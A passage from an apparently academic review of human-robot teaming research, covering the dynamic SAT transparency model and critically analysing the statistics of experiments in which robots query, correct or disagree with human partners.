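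In a 2018 press statement from the US Army Research Laboratory, *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent*, Chen describes bidirectional transparency as conceptually straightforward but "quite challenging to implement in real time". Chen offers the benefit of human transparency to the agent as a hypothesis. According to the statement, designers also need interfaces that support the exchange without overwhelming the human with information.

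IMPACT, a US military project in which one person managed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, came closest to a working version. The operator picked a "play", a template such as route reconnaissance with a given number of aircraft and ground vehicles. As Barnes and colleagues describe it, the operator then set priorities for timeliness, sensors and weapons. The software produced plans to suit these priorities and showed how well each plan met them. If the situation changed, the operator could revise the priorities and get a new plan. At the end of the project, serving military experts used the system in simulated missions involving all three services.

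This covers much of the bridge example and shows that operators can give software a usable statement of their priorities. However, the project's controlled experiments on transparency used a simpler simulation, in which college students reviewed plans and chose between them. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, the students in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) did best when the agent displayed its plan, reasoning and projections with their uncertainty, and they took no longer to respond. In a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, the fullest display again gave the best performance, but responses were slower. Neither experiment tested the effect of telling the agent what the human wanted. The 2018 paper suggested adding a chat box to the simulation for that purpose, and noted that this would require either extensive operator training or an agent that understood ordinary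 language well.

The same paper announced a study of the input controls planned for the Autonomous Squad Member, but there is little sign that it took place. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021), a set of slides from July of that year, surveys research based on the SAT model. It lists two studies of the squad robot, from 2017 and 2020, and reports their findings under agent transparency. It doesn't mention input controls, though a brief survey could have left out a small trial. Chen listed real-time generation of explanations and its effect on workload among the problems still open, as well as how a system that keeps learning should tell people about its new abilities.

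### Interaction and shared knowledge

The dynamic SAT model assumes that a team works better when its members know more about each other's goals, reasoning and expectations. By contrast, the psychologist Nancy Cooke's theory of interactive team cognition holds that a team's thinking takes place in what its members do together, such as asking questions, answering them and passing on information. As Barnes and colleagues summarize the theory, efficient teamwork depends more on effective interaction than on a large stock of shared knowledge, and each member must know when to volunteer information and when to ask for it.

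The best-known evidence for this view in human-agent teams comes from experiments by McNeese, Demir and Cooke, in which software acted as the pilot in a drone crew. Barnes and colleagues cite this research as finding that the hardest part of building the synthetic crew member was integrating it with the human ones. They also stress how hard it is to make software that anticipates what a partner will need to know. Holder and colleagues likewise report that agents are worse than people at recognising when someone needs information but hasn't asked for it. These findings fit Cooke's view, since a synthetic pilot could have an accurate picture of the mission and still fail to pass on a speed limit when a crewmate needs it. Shared knowledge still matters, though, because the pilot must know something about a crewmate's job to anticipate what that crewmate needs.

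The two views lead to different tests of an interface. A researcher guided by the SAT model would pause the task and ask what the supervisor knows about the agent. One guided by Cooke would record what information was exchanged, between whom, and whether it arrived in time. The supervisor at the bridge could pass the first test by understanding the agent's plan perfectly, but fail the second by telling the agent about the new urgency ten minutes late. The dynamic SAT model specifies in some detail what the two sides should tell each other, but gives little guidance on timing.

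### Later versions of the model

Barnes and Chen returned to the subject in "Human-agent bidirectional transparency", a chapter they wrote with Ning Wang and David Pynadath, who had worked on robots that explain their decisions. The chapter appeared in the book *Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021). It covers the SAT model, IMPACT and the squad robot, and connects them with explainable AI and with shared mental models based on theory of mind. A shared mental model is the overlapping knowledge that lets team members predict each other.

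The connection addresses a gap in the 2018 model, which requires the agent to understand its human partner but doesn't specify how. Barnes and colleagues describe earlier research by Wang and Pynadath in which a simulated robot on a reconnaissance mission used PsychSim and a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty to make recommendations and explain them. Participants trusted a robot that was sometimes wrong if it could explain its suggestions. This result alone doesn't show that their trust was well calibrated, because people may also trust an unreliable robot too much when its explanations sound convincing.

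Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, object that the dynamic SAT model does not make clear that transparency depends on shared mental models, and that a team needs more than transparency. In their alternative, the human and the AI each explore the world, update their mental model and act. They share part of what they learn and use the resulting joint understanding to plan and divide up the work. Their actions then change the world or reveal more about it, and the cycle begins again. Gao and colleagues want the partners' knowledge to be compatible, but not necessarily identical. The supervisor at the bridge could tell the agent that speed now matters more without passing on the whole intelligence report behind the change. This sets a sensible limit on what the human has to disclose, although the framework is theoretical and Gao and colleagues did not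 test it.

Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, identify another gap in the original SAT model, which does not describe how a display should highlight changes or help people and agents negotiate. They propose a "Goal Terrain", a shared picture of the team's goals, the dependencies between them, and any differences between the plan and what has happened. In their example, a scout team has to clear a suspicious package from a road before a convoy arrives. Its one drone can watch for enemy fighters or look for a remote detonator, but not both. If the team finds several packages instead of one, the display would offer alternatives such as calling for more help or slowing the convoy, with the projected result of each. People could also relax a constraint to see what new options that would allow. Carraway and colleagues had only a concept drawing of the display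 and left building and testing it for later.

The three kinds of information have lasted better than any particular account of how to exchange them. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) still uses them to sort what an agent should communicate, and recommends adjusting the level to the user and the task. For example, someone who knows a task well may be able to infer the agent's intent from its current state alone.

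Aharony and colleagues built a model that combines the 2014 SAT levels with Lyons's categories and adds information from human to robot, and they based the robotic exercise trainer Gymmy on it. Of the three versions they originally designed, the middle one chose the number of repetitions from what the trainee had told it at the start of the session and explained its choice, but did not adapt to the trainee's performance. It therefore came closest to isolating the effect of human disclosure. In a pilot study, 51 engineering students could not reliably tell the three versions apart, and the researchers dropped the middle one before the experiment with older adults. The version the older adults preferred used the trainee's own input and also tracked their performance, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

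## The 2019 experiment with a robot that asks about its teammate's priorities

An experiment at the University of Central Florida came closer than the exercise robot's trial to isolating the effect of asking people for their preferences, because it varied a robot's questions separately from the rest of its display. Shan Lakhmani, who helped develop the dynamic SAT model, ran the experiment for a doctoral dissertation funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*. Lakhmani (2019) called the model untested and set out to show that two-way communication could improve how a person and a robot work together. Participants did slightly worse at their own task when the robot questioned them, although they thought more highly of the robot.

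### The task and the two screens

In a cordon-and-search operation, some soldiers surround a building to keep people out while others search inside. In Lakhmani's simplified simulation, the robot searched the building and the participant stood guard outside. The robot might find money, weapons, information or a bomb. If someone approached the entrance, the participant had to alert the robot, which chased away any intruder who got in.

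Each participant sat in front of two monitors. One showed the area outside the building from a soldier's viewpoint. When a person or vehicle appeared, the participant clicked one of six buttons: person, dangerous person, vehicle, dangerous vehicle, obstacle (a vehicle that blocked the view) or intruder (someone approaching the building). If the participant clicked nothing within six seconds, the event counted as a miss.

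The other monitor showed the robot's interface, with a map, the view from the robot's camera, messages from command and a status panel. Three icons showed the robot's current goal, the priority behind it and the outcome the robot predicted, matching the three levels of the SAT model. For example, the icons might show that the robot was searching, prioritized its own safety and expected some damage. Its only other possible priority was to keep information flowing.

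In half of the scenarios, a second set of three icons showed what the robot believed about the participant's goal, priority and expected outcome. Lakhmani called a screen with only the robot's icons "agent transparency" and a screen with both sets "team transparency". The second set is a version of Lyons's robot-of-human transparency that covers the person's reasoning instead of their role and condition.

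### A question with two possible answers

In half of the scenarios, the robot also asked for the participant's current priority at each event. A box with the question replaced the status panel and the messages from command, and the participant clicked on either the flow of information or the robot's safety. Meanwhile, people and vehicles kept appearing on the other monitor.

Lakhmani called this "transactional communication", after a 1970 model by the communication theorist Dean Barnlund. In the simplest model, from Claude Shannon's information theory, a source sends a message through a channel that may be noisy, and a receiver decodes it. Hans Marko's 1973 extension gives each party a channel to the other, so both can send messages. Barnlund argued that people send and interpret messages at the same time, using gestures, tone and surroundings as well as words, and gradually build a shared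 meaning.

Two human guards at a cordon might communicate like this. One says "another van" in a worried voice. The other looks, notices the driver avoiding eye contact, and raises an arm to stop the van. The first guard sees this and moves into position to help. Both now treat the van as a threat, though neither has said it is dangerous.

Lakhmani acknowledged that a continuous exchange was not feasible with the simulated robot, and instead used separate questions and answers, with a box containing two buttons. One graph in the dissertation labels the same condition "bidirectional", which is a better description. The robot conveyed information through its icons in every scenario, and in half of them it also asked participants for information. Participants could report what they saw outside, but they could not volunteer a change of priority or question the robot's reasoning. They therefore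 lacked the privileged loop of the dynamic SAT model, in which a human can intervene in the agent's plan at any time.

### Participants and procedure

Lakhmani recruited 49 people through the university's participant pool and analysed the results of 40. He excluded six people because of equipment failures or experimenter errors, one who gave incomplete information, and two outliers. The remaining 27 women and 13 men were aged 18 to 43, with an average age of 21. Most had some college education and little experience with robots. Before the experiment, they worked through training slides, scored at least 80 per cent on a quiz after each part, and completed a practice scenario.

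The experiment had a 2 × 2 within-subjects design, in which every participant worked with all four combinations of the robot's communication (with or without queries) and its display (agent or team transparency). This design compares each person with themselves, so differences in skill between people have less effect on the result. Lakhmani varied the order of the combinations and told participants that they were working with a different robot each time.

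Each of the four scenarios lasted about six minutes, not counting interruptions for questions. Five freeze probes per scenario, each with ten questions, measured participants' situation awareness. After each scenario, participants completed standard questionnaires on workload, trust and impressions of the robot. Each session took up to four hours.

Lakhmani expected the queries to cause more errors and slower responses, but also to improve situation awareness, trust and participants' opinion of the robot. Lakhmani expected the second set of icons to reduce errors and bring similar benefits, and both additions to increase workload.

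### Fewer correct identifications and a better opinion of the robot

Five of the measures differed significantly between scenarios with and without queries. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the queries had no effect.

| Measure | With queries | Without queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications (out of 28) | 26.49 | 26.94 | .02 |
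| Misses | 1.15 | 0.84 | .04 |
| Animacy (how alive the robot seemed, from 1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.67 | .02 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.14 | .05 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.67 | .02 |

When the robot asked queries, participants made about one fewer correct identification every two scenarios and missed about one more event every three scenarios. They did not click the wrong button significantly more often. Lakhmani concluded that they understood what they saw but sometimes had trouble responding in time. Their median time for a correct response was about 1.9 seconds with or without the queries. The queries therefore seem to have caused occasional lapses, perhaps while participants were looking at the other monitor, rather than a general slowdown.

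Participants rated their workload about the same with queries as without, averaging about 45 and 44 respectively on a scale from 0 to 100. Lakhmani suggested that the extra effort was too small for people to notice, or that it did not show up in a rating of the whole task. A designer who relied only on the workload questionnaire would have missed the loss of accuracy.

Situation awareness was also the same, with about 67 per cent of the freeze questions answered correctly in both cases. Lakhmani took this to mean that asking people about their priorities does not make them pay more attention to whatever should influence those priorities. However, one of the ten freeze questions also asked for the participant's current priority, in almost the same words as the robot's query, so participants had to think about their priority five times even in scenarios without queries. This may have hidden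 some of the benefit of the robot's question.

The queries did not affect trust either, but this is weak evidence about trust in the robot, because the questionnaire asked about automation in general, such as whether automated systems are reliable. A participant could trust one robot more than another and still give the same answers after both scenarios. Lakhmani had also planned to account for participants' unconscious attitudes toward automation, using a word-sorting test they took beforehand. Scores on this test depended heavily on which word pairs came first, so Lakhmani standardised the scores and divided participants into two groups. The groups did not differ in how the robot's behaviour affected their trust.

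Participants' better opinion of the robot that asked questions fits earlier research in social robotics. Lakhmani cites a 2010 study by Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, in which people taught concepts to a robot. They thought the robot was more intelligent and more enjoyable to teach when it asked questions. In a 2013 study by Kühnlenz and colleagues, a robot that asked about people's feelings and matched its facial expression to their mood seemed more animate and more humanlike. In Lakhmani's experiment, the questions did not make the robot seem more humanlike, perhaps because it had no face. They did not affect how safe it seemed either. *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency*, a conference paper by Lakhmani, Wright and colleagues (2019), also addressed attitudes toward robots.

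Lakhmani saw practical value in these impressions, because people may be more willing to answer questions from a robot they like and to go along with one that seems intelligent. But the queries made the robot seem more intelligent without making it more capable. If people rely on a robot more because it asks questions, they may also follow it when it is wrong. The experiment did not test this, since participants never had to accept or reject the robot's decisions.

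### The robot's model of the human made little difference

The second set of icons had no significant effect on any measure when Lakhmani averaged over scenarios with and without queries. The effect on comprehension came closest to significance. Participants answered about 77 per cent of the comprehension questions in the freezes correctly when they could see the robot's model of them, and 72 per cent when they could not (p = .07). This small gain is unsurprising, because one of the three comprehension questions was about the participant's own priority, which the icons had displayed.

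The dissertation reports the same test results for questions about what would happen next as for the comprehension questions. The repeated figures look like a copying error, because scores on the prediction questions were almost identical with and without the icons, at about 43 per cent. Lakhmani cites both results as a reason to develop the display further, but only the comprehension result gives any support to the idea.

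Lakhmani suspected that participants looked at the second set of icons only occasionally, because they had learned in training what the robot was likely to believe about them and already knew their own priorities. They might also have read the two sets as a single unit, which would explain why the additional icons did not increase their reported workload. Lakhmani did not record eye movements, so the experiment could not confirm either explanation.

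An earlier experiment had also failed to raise trust by adding detail about a robot's reasons. Lakhmani suggested that once a display covers a robot's plan, reasoning and predictions, further information about how the robot works brings diminishing returns. But the icons added in the 2019 experiment were about the participant, and people may value seeing a robot's information about them because they can catch its mistakes.

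### Why the queries cost accuracy on only one of the displays

The queries reduced the number of correct identifications on average, but their effect differed between the two displays. This table gives the average number of correct identifications, out of 28, for each combination of display and query condition.

| Robot's display | Without queries | With queries |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning only (agent transparency) | 27.30 | 26.28 |
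| Its own reasoning and its model of the participant (team transparency) | 26.58 | 26.70 |

On the simpler display, the queries reduced the score by about one identification per scenario. When the robot also showed its model of the participant, the score was about the same with and without queries. The effect of the queries thus depended on the display, which is called an interaction in statistics.

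Lakhmani explained this result through communication overhead, a term from research on human teams for the time and attention that exchanging information takes from the task. According to Lakhmani, the additional icons also created overhead, so participants who had to deal with them had already lost some accuracy and no longer benefited from a robot that asked nothing.

This explains why the simpler display without queries produced the best score, but not why the two additions together lowered it less than either did alone. Adding only the queries lowered the best score by 1.03 identifications, and adding only the extra icons lowered it by 0.73. If these effects were independent, participants who had both should have scored about 25.5, but they scored 26.70.

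One possible reason is that the additional icons made the queries easier to answer. They showed the participant's current priority on the same screen as the robot's question about it. With the simpler display, participants had to work out their priority from memory or from events outside the building. Lakhmani did not test this explanation, but a later experiment could do so by showing the participant's goal and expected outcome but not their priority.

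The interaction may also be a chance result. The test statistic was 3.97, and the threshold for significance with this number of participants is about 4.09, so the p-value is slightly above .05. The dissertation rounds it to .05 and describes the interaction as significant. Lakhmani had predicted a different interaction, in which the simpler display with queries would do worse than the other three combinations. That combination did have the lowest score, but it was less than half an identification below either version of the fuller display.

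### The answers could not improve the robot's plans

The simulation was "canned", meaning that events followed a script. Participants could not improve the robot's plan by answering its question, or prevent the team from failing by looking at the robot's model of them. The robot also never misread a participant, so, as Lakhmani pointed out, participants never had to notice and correct such an error.

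The robot was also limited in what it could learn from the answers. The freeze question about the participant's priority had a correct answer, so the priority apparently depended on events in the scenario and not on what the participant wanted. The search drone's operator had changed her priority because of news the drone could not access, but Lakhmani's participants had no such private information. The robot's question was more like a check on whether they remembered their training than a request for their intent.

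Lakhmani's experiment therefore could not measure whether human disclosure leads to better plans, but it did measure how much the robot's questions interfered with the guard's task. Whether the interruptions are worthwhile depends on what an answer can change. One additional miss in every three scenarios might be acceptable if the answers kept a robot from wasting time in the wrong building, but not if the person the guard missed was carrying a bomb and the robot already knew what the guard wanted.

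The participants were also the robot's partners, not its supervisors. They could do their own job of identifying people and vehicles without understanding the robot's reasoning. Lakhmani noted that understanding the robot is part of a supervisor's job. A supervisor who had to approve the robot's plans would have more reason to check whether it had understood their priorities, so the small effect of the additional icons may not carry over to supervisory control.

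### How strong the evidence is

Lakhmani measured 15 outcomes, counting situation awareness overall and at each of its three levels. The analysis tested each outcome for an effect of the queries, an effect of the display and an interaction between them, which makes about 45 tests. At a threshold of .05, about two would be significant by chance even if the robot's behaviour had no effect. The dissertation does not mention a correction for this. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a result would need a p-value of about .001, and the smallest p-values in the experiment were .02.

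There are still reasons to take the effects of the queries seriously. All five significant main effects came from the queries rather than the display, whereas chance results would probably have been more scattered. Lakhmani had also predicted the direction of each effect. But the five results are not independent. Every event ended as a correct identification, a wrong click or a miss, so correct identifications fall automatically when misses rise. People who like a robot may also rate it more highly on other qualities. The results therefore amount to roughly two findings, a small loss of accuracy and a better impression of the robot.

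The queries had modest effects. According to the results chapter, they explained about 6 per cent of the variation in correct identifications (the discussion chapter gives 4 per cent), 3 per cent in misses, and between 6 and 8 per cent in the three ratings. The task was also easy. Participants identified at least 26 of the 28 events on average in every condition, which left little room for the additional icons to improve their accuracy.

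Lakhmani acknowledged that the participants were civilians who lacked soldiers' knowledge of such operations, and that a real cordon involves more people and more complicated events. It is hard to say how this affected the result. Trained soldiers might answer a familiar question almost without thinking, so the queries would disrupt them less. But they would also have more to watch, so looking away for a moment could be more dangerous. Lakhmani calculated that the sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but it could easily have missed small ones, so the lack of a difference in situation awareness or workload doesn't prove that the queries had no effect on them.

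### Spoken replies and displays that people need to use

Lakhmani's main proposal for reducing the burden was to let people answer aloud. It was based on multiple resource theory, the psychologist Christopher Wickens's idea that two tasks interfere less when they use different channels, such as sight and hearing. Participants in the experiment had to use their eyes and the mouse for both tasks. If they could have replied aloud, they would not have needed to move the mouse to the other monitor and back. Lakhmani had adapted the robot's interface from a prototype that already accepted speech and gestures, but the experiment used only icons and clicks.

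Speech might only partly solve the problem. Participants would still have to think about the answer, and they would have to look away to read the question if it still appeared as text on the second monitor. A soldier may also need to listen to a radio or keep quiet. Lakhmani suggested simpler changes too, such as putting the question close to the identification buttons or on a tablet. Future experiments could vary how often the robot asks and what it asks about.

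Until such changes prove effective, Lakhmani thought visual queries were best suited to situations where missing an event matters little, such as entertainment, or when a person and a robot are planning ahead. For example, a robot could ask about the guard's priorities before the search begins. This would avoid interrupting the guard, but the robot would not learn of priorities that change during the mission.

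Lakhmani recommended showing the robot's model of the human in a display that people need for their task, or in one that the robot or the human can bring to the foreground when it matters. In the cordon task, the robot might highlight its estimate of the guard's priority only when that estimate is about to change the search. The guard would then have a reason to look, provided the estimate could be wrong and correcting it made a difference. In a 2022 follow-up experiment, Wright and colleagues had the robot sometimes misjudge what was happening outside the building, so that participants had to correct it.

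## The 2022 experiment with a robot that checks its understanding and may disagree

In the 2022 follow-up by Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, the robot checked its understanding with the participant and, in one condition, could disagree with the participant's answer. The researchers expected this to damage people's trust in the robot. They found no sign that it did, but participants whose robot replied to them tended to identify pedestrians more slowly and less accurately.

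### How the exchange worked

The task was again the simulated cordon and search, but the robot now also watched the road outside the building. When a person entered the area, the robot displayed its assessment of whether they were dangerous and whether they were passing by or trying to get into the building. It then asked the participant if this was accurate. Participants who answered no chose one of three other descriptions.

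If the robot identified an armed man heading for the door as an unarmed passer-by, the participant would reject that interpretation and pick the right one from the list. The exchange ended there for 15 participants, but for the other 17, the robot reviewed the answer and reported whether it agreed.

Wright and colleagues called these conditions "directive" and "nondirective", after Norton's 1978 account of communication styles. Norton described directive speakers as dominant, precise and often contentious, and nondirective speakers as friendly, tactful and encouraging of other people's ideas. The labels fit awkwardly because the robot that could contradict people was the nondirective one. The practical difference was whether the robot replied, so "reply group" and "no-reply group" are clearer names.

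The 32 participants were students and local residents aged 18 to 26. Each stayed in one group and completed two scenarios with different task loads. In the quiet scenario, a person or vehicle appeared about every ten seconds, and in the busy one about every five. (The abstract of the technical report describes the two factors the wrong way round, but the method section is clear.)

### Slower and less accurate with pedestrians

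The table compares how well the groups identified people. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Traffic | Reply group | No-reply group | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correctly identified | Busy | 60.0% | 77.3% | 0.63 |
| | Quiet | 67.9% | 75.0% | 0.31 |
| Time to identify a person | Busy | 4.9 s | 3.9 s | 0.54 |
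| | Quiet | 4.3 s | 3.5 s | 0.64 |
| Armed people correctly identified | Busy | 77.0% | 86.1% | 0.44 |
| | Quiet | 88.2% | 92.8% | 0.30 |
| Time to identify an armed person | Busy | 6.0 s | 4.0 s | 0.85 |
| | Quiet | 4.0 s | 4.2 s | 0.08 |

Only one of these differences was statistically significant: in busy traffic, the reply group took two seconds longer to identify armed people (p = .022). Wright and colleagues acknowledged that their tests had little chance of detecting real differences, so for this task they set the p-values aside and treated any d above 0.5 as worth reporting. But a small sample makes effect sizes uncertain too. For the accuracy of identifying people in busy traffic, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for d runs from −0.1 to 1.4, so the robot's replies may have reduced accuracy greatly or not at all. The researchers also counted the results for accuracy in identifying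 armed people as support for their prediction, although those effects fell short of their own 0.5 threshold.

The paper gives two figures for the reply group's accuracy with people in busy traffic. The 60.0 per cent in the table comes from an appendix and covers 14 of the 17 participants. The main text gives 49.4 per cent, which is the average if the other three scored zero, and describes it as no better than chance. Adding zeros for the two people missing from the no-reply group lowers that group's average to 67 per cent, so the gap remains about 17 points. The comparison with chance is wrong for either figure, because participants had to distinguish more than two kinds of event.

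The groups performed about equally well with vehicles, correctly identifying 82 to 88 per cent of suspicious trucks and 89 to 94 per cent of stopped vehicles in about the same time. Wright and colleagues attribute the contrast with pedestrians to how many looks each target needed. Suspicious trucks were all of one type and colour, so one glance was enough. A stopped vehicle might need a second glance, and a pedestrian several, to check for a weapon or a turn toward the building. Reading the robot's replies would therefore interfere most with identifying pedestrians.

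Timing could also explain the lower accuracy with people. The robot started an exchange when a person appeared, so its reply arrived when the participant needed to watch that person. If it had asked about trucks, accuracy with trucks might have suffered instead. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the robot ask about both people and trucks.

Both groups answered about two thirds of the robot's own questions correctly. In busy traffic, the reply group took slightly longer to answer (4.0 seconds against 3.6). Wrong answers generally came faster than right ones, which suggested to the researchers that people were rushing.

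An error rate of one in three is a good reason to let a robot disagree, since a hurried person may wrongly correct it. However, Wright and colleagues do not report how often the robot disagreed or whether it was right when it did. The exchange also ended with the robot's reply, so a participant who realised their mistake could not change their answer.

### Why the questionnaire and the eye tracker disagreed

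The two groups reported almost the same overall workload, averaging about 52 out of 100 in the reply group and 53 in the no-reply group. The no-reply group reported more physical demand (19 versus 9), even though everyone sat at a desk and used a mouse.

The reply group seemed to be working harder, based on the eye-tracking data. In busy traffic, their blinks lasted 0.47 seconds on average, compared with 0.27 in the no-reply group (d = 0.95). The difference was about as large in quiet traffic. Wright and colleagues interpret longer blinks as a sign of greater mental workload. The reply group also made more fixations in busy traffic (866 against 821), which is consistent with having to keep checking the communication window for the robot's reply.

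The researchers suggest that participants' answers to the workload questionnaire may have depended on how well they thought they did. The reply group received informal positive and negative feedback on their answers. Earlier research suggests that such feedback makes people at work feel more competent, which may have made the extra effort seem lighter. The no-reply group had no help in judging their performance, so they may have found the task more demanding.

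In a journal article on the same study, Wright, Lakhmani and Chen also suggest feedback as a possible reason for the mismatch, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The closest measure of how competent participants felt was the questionnaire item on their own performance, and the groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Adding a third group, in which the robot replied only that it had received the answer, could help test the explanation. These participants would have an extra message to read but no verdict on their answer. If feedback makes the work feel lighter, they should report a higher workload than people who received a verdict.

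The blink results may also have less to do with workload than the researchers assume. If blink duration reflected workload, doubling the traffic should have lengthened blinks, but it made no significant difference in either group. Longer blinks can be a sign of drowsiness instead. Because the groups contained different people, some members of the reply group may also have been naturally slow blinkers. The researchers do not describe measuring blinks before the task, which could have ruled this out.

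Pupils were slightly wider in the busy scenario, at least in the reply group, but pupil size did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall questionnaire scores barely changed when the traffic doubled. The two methods may have disagreed partly because neither tracked workload well in this task.

### Disagreement and trust

Average trust was between 5.3 and 5.6 on a seven-point scale in both groups and both scenarios. The robot's replies had no detectable effect on how humanlike, animate, likeable, intelligent or safe it seemed, but both groups found it more animate and likeable in the scenario with quiet traffic.

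Situation awareness did not differ between the groups either, though the published results contain errors. The table lists 34 participants instead of 32 and gives identical scores for questions about perceiving events and questions about understanding them.

Wright and colleagues conclude that designers can give an agent the "final say" in an exchange "with little concern" when it is important to do so. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 32 people that could easily have missed moderate effects on trust. Taking two seconds longer to spot an armed person would also concern anyone guarding a real building, although the researchers limit the benefits of the extra exchange to tasks where timing is not crucial.

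"Final say" is also ambiguous, because the robot had the last word in the conversation but no authority to overrule the participant. A supervisor can allow an agent to object and still expect it to follow the instruction. For example, an agent that disagreed with a supervisor's description of a pedestrian could report the weapon it had detected and leave the decision to the supervisor. This would preserve the human's special power in the dynamic SAT model while giving the supervisor a chance to notice a mistake.

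Stable trust is not necessarily a good result either, because nobody can tell whether the participants' trust was well calibrated without knowing how accurate the robot's verdicts were.

How a robot words an objection may matter as much as whether it is allowed to object. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) studied how a robot should phrase its response when it does not comply with a request. People judged politeness strategies that used direct, formal language to be more effective and appropriate than those that used indirect, informal language.

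Preferences also differ between cultures. Wright and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Rau and colleagues in which Chinese participants were more willing to accept a robot's suggestions when it communicated implicitly, while German participants were more willing when it communicated explicitly. An objection that seems tactful to one supervisor may therefore be too vague for another.

### Corrections that changed nothing

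Participants' answers did not affect the outcome of the simulation, so correcting the robot's reading of pedestrians could not improve its search. The experiment measured the effort of correcting a robot but, like the 2019 experiment, could not measure the benefit.

The corrections were also unusually easy, because one of the robot's three descriptions was always right and participants only had to recognise it. A supervisor in the field might find that none of the options fits and have to explain what the agent has missed. That would take longer, and the agent might misunderstand.

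Participants could correct facts about passers-by, such as whether someone was armed, but could not tell the robot what they wanted it to do. In their introduction, Wright and colleagues point out that squad leaders will need to give agents new goals. They add that researchers had yet to explore how being able to do so affects people's trust and awareness, and their experiment did not answer that question.

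In the introduction, the researchers also say they will compare one-way with two-way communication to assess the original SAT model against the dynamic one. But both groups answered the robot's questions, so the experiment had no one-way condition and compared two kinds of two-way exchange. In their conclusion, the researchers cite earlier work, including a 2019 paper by Lakhmani and colleagues, as demonstrating the benefits of two-way communication. In Lakhmani's dissertation experiment, however, the robot's questions slightly reduced participants' accuracy.

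Wright and colleagues also looked for links between the results and three personal traits: unconscious attitudes toward automation, working memory and control of attention. They discuss correlations with p-values up to .08, which they call "moderately significant". In one of these, participants with more positive unconscious attitudes made more false reports of people in the area. The appendix lists 234 correlations, of which about 19 should reach that threshold by chance. Only 13 did, so these findings give little reason to design different interfaces for different people.

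### Later comparisons of one-way and two-way exchange

Other researchers have since run experiments with the one-way conditions that the 2022 study lacked. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that two-way messaging was associated with worse performance. The 68 participants played an online cooking game in which a person and an AI agent shared a kitchen and prepared burgers against the clock. Both could send messages in one group, while in the others only the human, only the agent, or neither could.

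Each participant played three games with each of two versions of the agent, and the researchers used the best score with each version. Averaged across the two versions, the scores were:

| Who could send messages | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 179 |
| Human only | 172 |
| Agent only | 169 |
| Both | 164 |

Communication had a statistically significant effect on the score. Participants said that sending messages added to their work and that the agent's messages were hard to follow while playing. They preferred to watch what the agent did.

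Most participants in the two-way group sent fewer than one message per game on average. They moved their chef with the keyboard but had to use the mouse to choose a message, so each message interrupted the cooking. As a result, many two-way games must have resembled those in which only the agent could write, and the two groups' scores were fairly close.

The kitchen also gave people little reason to write, because both partners could see every ingredient, every order and each other's movements. The cooking game shows that communication can be a poor use of time when partners can already see most of what they need to know. A message could be worth the interruption when one partner knows something the other can't observe. For example, the search operator heard on the radio where the hikers were heading, which her drone could not learn by watching her.

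Spoken replies worked better in an experiment with assistive robots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a robot arm with 18 residents of an independent-living community, aged 74 to 90. The robot scratched their forearm, fed them applesauce or wiped their arm with a dry cloth, and they could tell it to move, speed up or press harder. A language model turned each request into a change in the robot's motion, which the robot made after an average pause of 1.7 seconds.

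Each participant tried three versions of the robot on every task. The two-way version confirmed each change aloud, or asked a question if the request was unclear. The one-way version followed clear requests without speaking and ignored unclear ones. The third version paused as if it were processing the request, then carried on as before.

Participants rated the two-way version as more interactive than the one-way version (p < .001). They were also more confident that it had understood them and said they could tell more easily what had changed (both p < .05), but they did not feel significantly more successful or more in control. All 18 participants preferred the two-way version, although one thought its confirmations might become annoying over time. Participants were more consistently positive about its questions, which followed 17 per cent of their requests, than about its confirmations.

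Participants did not always notice when they were using the version that ignored requests. On the scratching task, they could see that the robot had not moved to the right spot, and they rated their success very low. But when they asked it to wipe harder or more gently, many believed that it had obeyed, and their ratings of success did not differ significantly from those for the two-way version. People may therefore assume that a robot has complied when it has not, especially if the change is hard to see or feel. A spoken confirmation can reduce that risk, but only if it accurately reflects what the robot does.

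Neither experiment involved a supervisor changing the priorities behind an agent's plan. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) comes closer. It compares a robot that learned a person's values and adapted to them with one that learned them without adapting and one that did not learn them. It does not compare one-way with two-way communication.

When the robots started without an informed estimate of the person's values, participants found the adaptive robot less frustrating than the other two and rated their own performance higher when working with it. When the robots started with an informed estimate, participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between robots. Telling an agent one's priorities may likewise help most when the agent starts with little information about them, provided it then acts on what it learns.

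## Flight planning in which the operator sets the agent's priorities

When an aircraft cannot land at its destination, a flight planner from NASA's Ames Research Center recommends other airports. The operator can set the planner's priorities by changing how much each factor counts, then ask for a new ranking.

The planner became part of a research programme on flying airliners with one pilot instead of two. A lone pilot has more work and nobody to catch mistakes, so the researchers looked for help from software and staff on the ground. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Automation Teaming*, describe six experiments from the programme. In the fourth, dispatchers and airline pilots found the planner useful but had trouble with its risk ratings. One participant could not tell whether the planner was prioritising weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement.

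The researchers looked for a remedy in crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share information and check each other's decisions. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues (2018) trace this training to accidents in which the crew's teamwork failed, including one in which a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted the crew until the aircraft crashed. Shively and colleagues argue that software needs a way to receive information as well as give it, because a pilot may know more than the software about the hospitals near an airport.

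### How operators see and change the weights

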